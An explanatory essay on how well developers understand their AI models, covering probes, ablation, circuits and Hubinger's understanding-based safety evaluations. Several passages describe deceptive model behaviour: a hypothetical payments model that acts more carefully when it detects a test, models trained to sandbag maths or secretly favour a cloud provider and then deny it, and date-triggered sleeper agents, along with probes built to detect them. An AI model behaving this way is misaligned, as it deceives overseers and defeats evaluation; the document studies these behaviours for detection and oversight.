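# Measuring How Well Developers Understand Their Own AI Systems

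## What it means for developers to understand a model

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that nobody sets by hand. Its developers choose an architecture (the layout of the calculation), a body of training data and an objective, such as guessing the next word of a text. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's score on the objective. After enough steps, the program can translate, write code or prove theorems, and nobody has had to work out how to do any of these things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Measuring a developer's understanding means finding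 out how much the developer knows about those mechanisms.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes neural networks as grown rather than built, and points out the oddity that nothing in them is hidden. Developers can read every weight, repeat any calculation exactly and change any intermediate value, which no biologist can do with a cell. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a machine that processes information: what it computes and why, the procedure it follows, and the physical workings that carry out the procedure. Developers know the physical workings of a neural network almost completely, but they don't know the procedure it follows.

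The procedure a model learns can be strange. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network used Fourier transforms, which rewrite numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. They also mention image classifiers that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A classifier that relies on fingers does well on anglers' photographs, and its developers may notice nothing wrong until someone tests it on a picture of a fish in water.

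### Looking inside a network

A network calculates in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another:

$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}\big(a^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad y = a^{(L)}$$

Here $x$ is the input in numerical form, $f^{(l)}$ is layer $l$'s calculation, $L$ is the number of layers and $y$ is the output. The numbers in $a^{(l)}$ are the activations at layer $l$. Unlike the weights, which are fixed once training ends, activations change with the input. In the language models behind chatbots, the layers contain neurons, which are single units of calculation, and attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

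The simplest tool for studying activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from them. For example, a researcher might collect activations for a few thousand sentences, label each sentence as French or English, fit the classifier to some of them and test it on the rest. Unlike probing, ablation changes the network's activations. The researcher replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or its value on another input, and looks for changes in the output. In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another, for example from a run on a French sentence into a run on an English one, to see whether the output turns French. With enough of these experiments, researchers may identify a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to produce a given behaviour.

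Single neurons are poor units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the space of activations that they take to stand for one concept each. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They need separate evidence that a dictionary entry matches a single concept.

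### Three things a developer may know

When developers claim to understand a model, they may mean that they can predict what it will do, including on inputs nobody has tried (behavioural knowledge). They may also mean that they know which internal parts produce that behaviour and how (mechanistic knowledge), or why training produced those parts and not others (knowledge of training).

Developers can understand a model in one way without understanding it in others. Someone who has read a million transcripts may predict a chatbot's answers quite well without knowing which layers matter. A researcher who has traced a circuit may not know which training documents produced it, or whether next year's model will have it. A developer who knows that the training data rewarded flattery may rightly expect a flattering model without having looked inside it.

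Sharkey and colleagues define understanding so as to join mechanism to behaviour: it is the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict what it does, or to reach some practical goal such as controlling it more precisely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are stricter about what counts as a mechanistic explanation. They set four conditions:

- It is model-level: it concerns the network itself, and not the product around it with its search tools and stored instructions.
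- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things really present in the network and not to convenient fictions.
- It is causal-mechanistic: it goes step by step from input to output and leaves no gap.
- It is falsifiable, so that some experiment could show it to be wrong.

These conditions exclude many of the explanations developers give. For example, "The model refuses because we trained it to be safe" gives a purpose, like "the heart is for pumping blood," but doesn't explain how the model produces the refusal.

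Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over some set of data, to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. If two students get the same answer by different methods, a description of one student's method would match the other student's answer but not the steps that led to it.

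Some limits on mechanistic knowledge follow from the definition. Companies deploy products that often combine several models and outside tools, so explaining one network may do little to explain how the whole product behaves. The precision needed depends on the purpose, since guaranteeing safety requires a more detailed explanation than making a rough adjustment. The pursuit of mechanistic knowledge also rests on the conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in a network's workings, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call Explanatory Optimism but do not argue for. If networks rely heavily on concepts that no human can grasp, there is a limit to how much mechanistic knowledge developers can gain, and nobody yet knows where that limit is.

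### Why the feeling of understanding is poor evidence

Philosophy and psychology both give reasons to distrust developers' own answers about whether they understand their model, although asking them would be the easiest way to find out.

Many philosophers treat understanding as a grasp of how things depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of mechanics who understand engines, and so can make sense of one they have never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Philosophers disagree about whether this takes a special mental ability. Kareem Khalifa thinks it takes only the abilities scientists ordinarily use to test hypotheses. The dispute matters little for measurement, because on either view people who understand something can do things that others cannot. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*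 (Ylikoski, 2009) lists three ways to show understanding of something: controlling it, predicting it, and explaining it by answering questions about what would have happened had something been different. Understanding comes in degrees, and the number and variety of such questions a person can answer is a rough measure of it.

*Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) argues that understanding something requires grasping a correct explanation of it, not just having one. For example, an automated tool might give an AI company an accurate diagram of a circuit that no employee can use. *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019) grades understanding by how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person is in relying on it.

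That list does not include how confident the person feels. Trout (2002) argues that the sense of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, yet it drives which explanations people accept.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Ylikoski reports a strong drop across several studies, with participants often shocked at their own ignorance. Keil named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. General overconfidence does not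 account for it, because the effect is larger for mechanisms than for facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta).

Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes, and most of them seem to apply to neural networks. People confuse what they could learn by inspecting an object with what they already know, and developers can inspect every weight of a network. People who gain an insight at one level ("this part handles grammar") assume that they also understand the levels below. Explanations have no obvious end point, so it is hard to test one's own understanding. People also seldom have to explain how something works, so they rarely find out that they can't. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds a confusion that comes from language. Someone who asks "how does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know how to operate it,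 so people who can operate a device may answer yes when asked whether they know how it works.

These experiments used household objects, so applying the result to AI developers is an inference. Expertise may not be much protection, though, since *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes reports of the illusion in experts as well as novices. Ylikoski argues that scientists are in some ways worse placed than Keil's participants, who eventually read a correct expert account. A scientist at the edge of a field has no such account to compare against. Scientists also rely on colleagues whose competence they cannot judge. Both problems apply to a company where hundreds of people each know one part of how a model was made.

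In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) argues that every scientific explanation is incomplete and that this alone is not a cause for alarm. Heck recommends stating hypotheses formally and in advance to expose the gaps. For developers, this would mean writing down what they think they know about a model before anyone tests it.

### Hubinger's proposal

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) that outsiders should examine how well developers understand their models, as well as how the models behave. A behavioural evaluation gives a model tasks and grades the outputs. Hubinger thinks this is reasonable for assessing capabilities but shaky for assessing alignment, which is whether the model's aims are the ones its developers want. A model might behave well only because it is being tested, and the testers would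 have to outwit a capable adversary to catch it.

If a model hides a skill, further training on that skill tends to bring it out, because poor answers score badly. But a model that only pretends to have good aims already gives answers that score well, so training does not push it to stop pretending.

He proposes instead to examine whether developers can tell what kind of model their training has produced, and why it produced that one. This covers knowledge of training as well as of the finished model. He would keep behavioural tests and use capability tests to set how much understanding developers must show, with more required for more capable models.

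Hubinger sets two requirements for a standard of model understanding. First, it should be method-agnostic, accepting understanding from any source rather than insisting on mechanistic interpretability, partly because techniques change and partly because developers will more readily agree to a standard that leaves the method open. Second, it should demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, though he concedes that there may be no existing example of anyone understanding a model that well. The two requirements are hard to meet together, because an examiner who must accept any kind of evidence has trouble saying beforehand how much is enough, and specifying the amount usually means having a particular method in mind. Hubinger looked at three candidates, causal scrubbing (a test of circuits), auditing games (hunts for planted problems) and prediction of a model's behaviour, and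 found each insufficient by itself.

In follow-up comments he added that he prefers worst-case to average-case guarantees. An average-case guarantee says that an explanation holds for most inputs of some familiar kind. A worst-case guarantee says that it holds for every input, including the rare one on which the model does something terrible. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) provides a framework for quantifying the difference. It defines understanding of a subject by performance on questions about it. The person or machine being tested must reach a passing average, say 0.7, and must almost never give a ridiculous answer. For a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, the rate of such answers must be about 0.0005 or lower. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, an examiner would need roughly 5,800 randomly chosen questions in a row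 without a ridiculous answer. Confirming a rate of one in a million or lower would take about three million.

A small random sample can thus establish that a model does well on average, but establishing that its failure rate is tiny takes a very large one. Random sampling also provides no evidence about inputs unlike those in the sample. Leyton-Brown and Shoham show that explanations reduce the number of questions needed, since a correct explanation of one answer settles many similar questions. Mechanistic knowledge is attractive largely because a correct account of how a mechanism works could likewise cover inputs that nobody has tried.

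Hubinger also offered two ideas that were more concrete. The first was to test whether a developer can remove a bad behaviour found by a red team, a group whose job is to provoke failures, purely by taking data out of the training set. This requires knowing which data caused the behaviour, whereas adding corrective examples requires little insight. It is the most direct test available for knowledge of training, but Hubinger accepted that retraining a large model each time would be too expensive. The second idea was to require developers to explain each failure after it happens. That is a lower bar, and it only helps while failures remain recoverable.

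### A ladder of claims

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected to the word "prove", arguing that scientists can refute hypotheses but never prove them. If that is right, an examiner should ask developers for claims specific enough to be refuted. Such a claim specifies the model, the behaviour, the inputs, a baseline for comparison and a result that would refute it.

In an invented example, a bank uses a language model, M, to handle payments, and M should ask for confirmation before any large transfer. It asks 98% of the time on the developer's test prompts but 80% of the time in real conversations. An engineer suspects that M has an internal signal for "this is a test" and asks more often when that signal is active. The engineer wants to explain the gap of 18 percentage points in a version of M whose weights were frozen on a stated date. The engineer could make any of five claims, each needing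 stronger evidence than the one before.

| Claim | What the engineer asserts | Inputs | Baseline | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Layer 20 activations distinguish test prompts from real ones | 2,000 prompts the probe has not seen, half of each kind | A probe that sees only word counts | The layer 20 probe does no better than word counts |
| It is used | Changing this information changes how often M asks | Real prompts, with layer 20 activations patched in from test prompts | Patches from other real prompts | Both kinds of patch leave the rate near 80% |
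| These parts suffice | Twelve attention heads produce the gap by themselves | Test and real prompts, with averages in place of everything outside the twelve | Twelve heads picked at random | The gap shrinks well below 18 points, or the random heads do as well |
| These parts are the whole account | Nothing else in M produces the gap | The same prompts, plus new languages and new kinds of payment | Ablation of twelve random heads | A gap remains after ablation of the twelve, or other heads can also produce it |
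| A mechanism is absent | After retraining, the new model M2 has no mechanism that makes it more careful under test | Anything M2 could receive | The same search on M, which has the mechanism | Any kind of input on which such a mechanism makes M2 more careful under test |

The lower part of this ladder follows one that *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl distinguishes association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence of one type does not support claims of the next. A successful probe shows only an association, which could arise because the test prompts are tidier than real ones and tidiness affects both the activations and M's behaviour.

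Patching avoids that problem but can fail to distinguish two properties that occur together in the experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, say that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the network uses that information, and if an intervention can make the network treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. M's activations could meet all three conditions for both "test" and "tidy", as long as every tidy prompt in the experiment was a test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case. A translation model has a neuron that drives its choice of a masculine word, and in the training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. The neuron may stand for "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or for "male", in which case it may not be. Finding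 out which requires inputs that have one property without the other. For M, the engineer would have to write some messy tests and find some tidy prompts from customers.

Researchers often move from "these parts suffice" to "these parts are the whole account" without noticing. Networks can have several pathways to the same output, and finding one that works does not rule out the others. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They based this on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the figure reflects loose wording rather than false findings. Examiners still have reason to ask which claim a developer is making.

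Absence is not on Pearl's ladder, and it is the hardest of the five to support. A failed search may only mean that the searcher had the wrong tool. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. An engineer who finds no test-detecting mechanism in M2 should therefore show that the same search finds the one in M. Even then, the result covers only mechanisms that resemble M's. Many of the assurances that people most want from an AI developer are claims of absence, such as that the model has no hidden aim or that it does not behave differently when unobserved. Meeting Hubinger's requirement of sufficiency, together with his preference for worst-case guarantees, would take evidence at this level.

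### Whether the number tracks the thing

Understanding can't be measured directly, so every measure of it is a proxy. Construct validity is the extent to which a proxy tracks what it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl discussed it in 1955. A vocabulary test may give the same score every time and still be a bad measure of intelligence. Likewise, a probe may consistently reach 95% accuracy without showing whether the model uses the information the probe detects, let alone whether the developer understands the model.

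AI research has a poor record on construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found widespread gaps. Those benchmarks test what models can do, which is surely easier to measure than what a developer knows. Lee and colleagues ask that claims made with interpretability methods be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They find that none of four common families of methods, including SAEs and probes, clearly meets all three standards.

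A proxy becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it, an effect known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. A developer can raise a score for understanding by understanding more or by working on whatever else affects the score, and the second is often easier. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), for example, directly rewards accurate reconstruction of activations from few features. Joshi and colleagues point out that many different dictionaries of features can score about equally well on this measure, so a good score does not show that the features match the concepts the network uses.

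The stakes are higher when a regulator or customer is watching the score. Hubinger feared that society might lock in one form of evaluation and treat passing it as synonymous with safety, which would make it nearly impossible to get developers to do anything further. The score can drift even if no one cheats. Suppose a developer can analyse a circuit in 20 defensible ways, and the results scatter around a true score of 70 with a standard deviation of 5. If the developer reports the best result, the reported score will average about 79, though no one will have learned anything more about the model.

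*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes a guard against this sort of selection. Whoever files a claim based on a circuit declares all the defensible analyses in advance, runs them, and reports the share that agree on the most common conclusion:

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ the number that lead to conclusion $c$. If 13 of the 20 agree, $\pi^*$ is 0.65, and the claim fails at a tolerance of 0.1, which requires 0.9. The proposal rests on one model and one task so far. It would stop a developer from choosing the most flattering analysis, but if all 20 analyses measure something other than understanding, they can agree perfectly and the claim will still pass.

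## Probe accuracy as evidence of what a network represents

Developers who say that their model "represents" something often have a probe in mind. Probes are popular because they require only labelled examples and a standard classifier. The engineer who wanted to know whether the bank's model M can tell test prompts from real ones might label 4,000 prompts, half tests and half real, and record M's activations at layer 20 on the last word of each. The engineer would then fit a classifier to the activations from 2,000 of the prompts and measure its accuracy on the other 2,000.

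The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define in essentially this form:

$$\hat{y} = g\big(W a^{(l)} + b\big)$$

Here $a^{(l)}$ is the list of activations at layer $l$, $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to the labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction, such as the probability that a prompt is a test. For a yes-or-no property, $W$ is a single direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one or more layers of neurons between the activations and the prediction, so it can find patterns that no single direction captures.

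Researchers report a probe's accuracy or its AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means performance no better than chance, and 0 means the probe scores every negative example above every positive one.

### Why accuracy can mislead

If M's probe reaches 95% accuracy, the engineer might conclude that M has an internal signal for "this is a test" and that the signal affects M's behavior. That conclusion could be wrong in three ways.

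The probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A large classifier could also learn to identify test prompts from their raw text, so a probe's success on the activations doesn't by itself show that the network distinguishes test prompts from others.

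An accurate probe may have found a property that only correlates with the one it was meant to detect, such as the tidiness of the test prompts. *Rift* (2026) reports a linear probe that separated a small language model's lies from its honest answers with a perfect score of 1.000. The probe was trained on 12 geography facts and also scored 1.000 on science and history. But all the lies came from the same prompt template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

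The network may also never use the information a probe detects. Activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads, and a probe will detect this as readily as anything else.

Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent, either. The probe may be too simple, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains probes to separate true from false statements of simple facts, and from layer 4 onwards they do so almost perfectly. On negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 have an AUROC near 0, so they systematically classify true statements as false. Probes from the middle layers work on both kinds of statement. A researcher who tested only layer 6 might have concluded that the model has no general representation of truth that also applies to negated statements.

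### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang devised a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe. They studied ELMo, a language model of the time, and the task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For their control task they drew a random label for every word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. The made-up labels reflect nothing about grammar, and a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on both sets of labels and subtracted:

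$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Made-up labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is the most accurate of the three probes by a tenth of a percentage point, but its accuracy is the weakest evidence about what ELMo represents. It also predicts 92.8% of meaningless labels correctly, so memorisation could account for nearly all of its success on the real ones. The linear probe memorises too, but far less. On a second task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, the large MLP is more accurate on meaningless labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

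Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have been slightly ahead in accuracy because a probe can easily identify the word from it.

A good control task must let the probe use the shortcut that the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to chains of thought, the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. Its probes predict whether patching in the activations from a given point in the chain will recover the answer. Earlier points succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the activations' position in the chain. One of the controls therefore shuffles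 the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, which means they detect more than position. If M's prompts came from a few dozen templates, the engineer could likewise give each template a random label.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible strategy on Hewitt and Liang's control task is pure memorisation, unlike in real language, where "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on made-up labels. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. High accuracy on a control task shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it did so on the real task. Selectivity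 also doesn't reveal the other two errors. M's probe could be highly selective and still be reading tidiness, which M might ignore.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to extract a property as well as how accurately a probe can do it. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the version that is easier to run, Alice sends a small first block of labels without any compression. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

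$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{B} \; \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{block } j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid a_i)}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $B$ is the number of blocks, $y_i$ is a label, $a_i$ stands for the activations that go with it, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $j$. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits, and one to which it gave 0.5 costs a full bit. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe finds it early and almost everything after that is cheap to send.

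Voita and Titov measured description length on the same ELMo tasks. Sending all 950,028 training labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. With an MLP probe on the first layer, the real labels took 96 kilobits and the made-up ones 515, a fivefold difference, although the accuracies were close, at 97.5% and 91.9%. On the layer below, which represents each word without its context, accuracy was misleadingly higher for the made-up labels (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the made-up labels still took more kilobits (302, compared with 173). When they repeated the comparison on that layer with ten different probe designs, accuracy was higher for the made-up labels in eight of them, but their description length was never shorter.

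A developer who reports description length therefore has less freedom to choose a probe that gives flattering results. But description length still measures only association. If tidiness and testing always occur together in M's prompts, the labels for one take exactly as many bits to send as the labels for the other.

### Removing the information

To find out whether a network uses a property, a researcher can delete it from the activations and see what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They first trained a linear probe for the property. If $w$ is the probe's direction, this formula removes it from the activations $a$:

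$$\tilde{a} = a - \frac{a^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Other directions may carry the same information, so the researchers trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a linear probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then ran the rest of BERT on the altered activations.

Any damage to the activations might hurt BERT's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second check, they gave the network the deleted labels back and retrained its output layer. If performance didn't recover, they had removed other information along with the property.

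In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it predicted 94% of words correctly before any information was removed. A probe could read broad parts of speech from its last layer with 92% accuracy. Removing that information cut word prediction to 62%, whereas removing random directions cut it only to 90%. A probe could also tell where phrases end with 83% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information raised word prediction slightly, from 94.0% to 94.3%. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the property's importance to the network, though six is a small sample.

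The result depends on whether the word BERT is predicting is hidden from it. When the word was hidden, as it mostly was in training, removing information about where phrases end lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. So BERT may make slight use of phrase endings after all.

Removal tests can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that if the output stays the same, the network may have another copy of the information elsewhere. A linear method can also leave nonlinear traces behind or remove too much. For example, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions to erase grammatical relations between words. Removing 738 random directions lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%, so the loss of grammatical information can explain little of the drop caused by removing the original 738.

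M's engineer could also take the component of the activations along the probe's direction from a test prompt and patch only that component into the activations for a real prompt. If M then asks for confirmation more often, the component affects its behaviour, even if it represents something other than what the probe was trained to detect.

### Probes for truth and deception

Much recent work on probes aims to detect when a model states something it believes to be false. A reliable lie probe would let developers check a model's statements about itself. Such probes usually score well on the kind of data they were trained on, so studies from the past two years have mostly tested them on other kinds of data.

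*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that truth probes generally fail to transfer from one task to another, and concludes that models have separate directions for truth in different tasks. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, think this conclusion is too strong. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the type they were trained on and transferred well to the other four. Their AUROCs were only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that true statements went against the instruction. But a single probe trained on all these kinds of data together did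 well on all of them, so there was a general direction that the probes trained on narrower data had missed.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the correlated properties that earlier probes had picked up. They had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer, and counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. In one test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character's prompt. In another, both the true and the false answer followed the character's prompt. A third test pitted truth against obedience: asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which follows it but is wrong. These are AUROCs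 for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest answers about cities, each followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| About 130,000 answers that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
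| True and false statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes have similar scores in the first column. On the obedience test, all three nearly always score the wrong answer higher, which suggests that they track whether the model is following instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the last probe themselves, on data built to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score on that test is expected. Its score on the characters is better evidence because its training data didn't include any. They expect that more confounders remain. On another model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all of their tests for correlated properties, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

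Developers worry most about lies that a model has learned in training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as doing badly on maths questions in English, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, and is 0.5 for guessing. The median for a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions fell from 0.85 on lies induced by prompts to 0.52 on the trained-in lies, while a "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. They also reran a 2025 study that had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. After they corrected an error in how its code set the threshold, the figure was 73.2%.

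Results like these depend on accurate labels. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it or may repeat it as a reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held beliefs contradicting what they said. They checked their own models by reading the chains of thought, which they acknowledge is circular because establishing what a model believes is already a form of lie detection.

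The most encouraging result so far comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. The false statements in these transcripts mostly contradict something earlier in the same conversation, so labeling them doesn't require guessing what a model believes. They also used larger probes that read several layers and many words at once. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' project, by asking each model about goals it had and goals it didn't have. On five of the eight, the probes distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997.

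The lowest score, 0.63, was for a model trained to do badly on maths questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal, and the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. One of the models on which the probe succeeded had learned to steer business customers, but not free users, towards a particular cloud provider. The probe caught this model's false denials to business customers almost perfectly (0.997), but mostly missed the same denials to free users (0.75). Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, and that this persona may not believe it has the goal. A simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny having lied, did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models against the probe's 0.908.

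### What a working probe tells its developer

A developer with a working lie probe has learned that something that accompanies lying can be read from certain layers, on inputs like those in the tests. This is the lowest step on the ladder of claims in the previous section. The developer has not learned how the model produces a lie or why training gave it a tendency to lie. The model also may not use the direction that the probe reads. When Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along their general truth direction, the model's preference for correct answers became slightly weaker. Pushing along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth made that preference slightly stronger.

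The defence of probes is that they can detect a behaviour without explaining it. Although Barez and colleagues insist that probes alone provide no mechanistic understanding, they give the example of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt that sets the date as 2024. Researchers at Anthropic built a detector for these models by comparing activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" It detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training examples included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A developer can use such a detector to stop the model in time without knowing how the trigger works.

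Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they help as one auditing tool among several, so it does little harm if they detect general misbehaviour instead of lying. The strong hope is that they support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". They judged the weak hope plausible and the strong one far from achievable. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes have since done much better on similar models, but errors like their misses with free users would undermine a claim that a model lacks a belief.

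A developer who defends a probe as a detector should have to show how well it detects. Performance depends on the type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and finds that matching the probe to the type of deception could improve AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. The false alarm rate also matters. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. With the threshold set to flag 2% of innocent turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent falsified something. At 1%, it caught 18.9% and would still have raised about a thousand false alarms per 100,000 innocent turns.

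## Circuit tests of which parts produce a behaviour

A probe can detect a behaviour without revealing which parts of the network produce it. A developer who claims to know those parts is claiming to have found a circuit. The usual evidence for a circuit is a faithfulness score, which measures how much of the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. The score depends heavily on how they do the ablation.

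### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example is a study of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how the model finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI).

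GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the other one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. Wang and colleagues measured its performance by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before converting the scores to probabilities, and the logit difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The average was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

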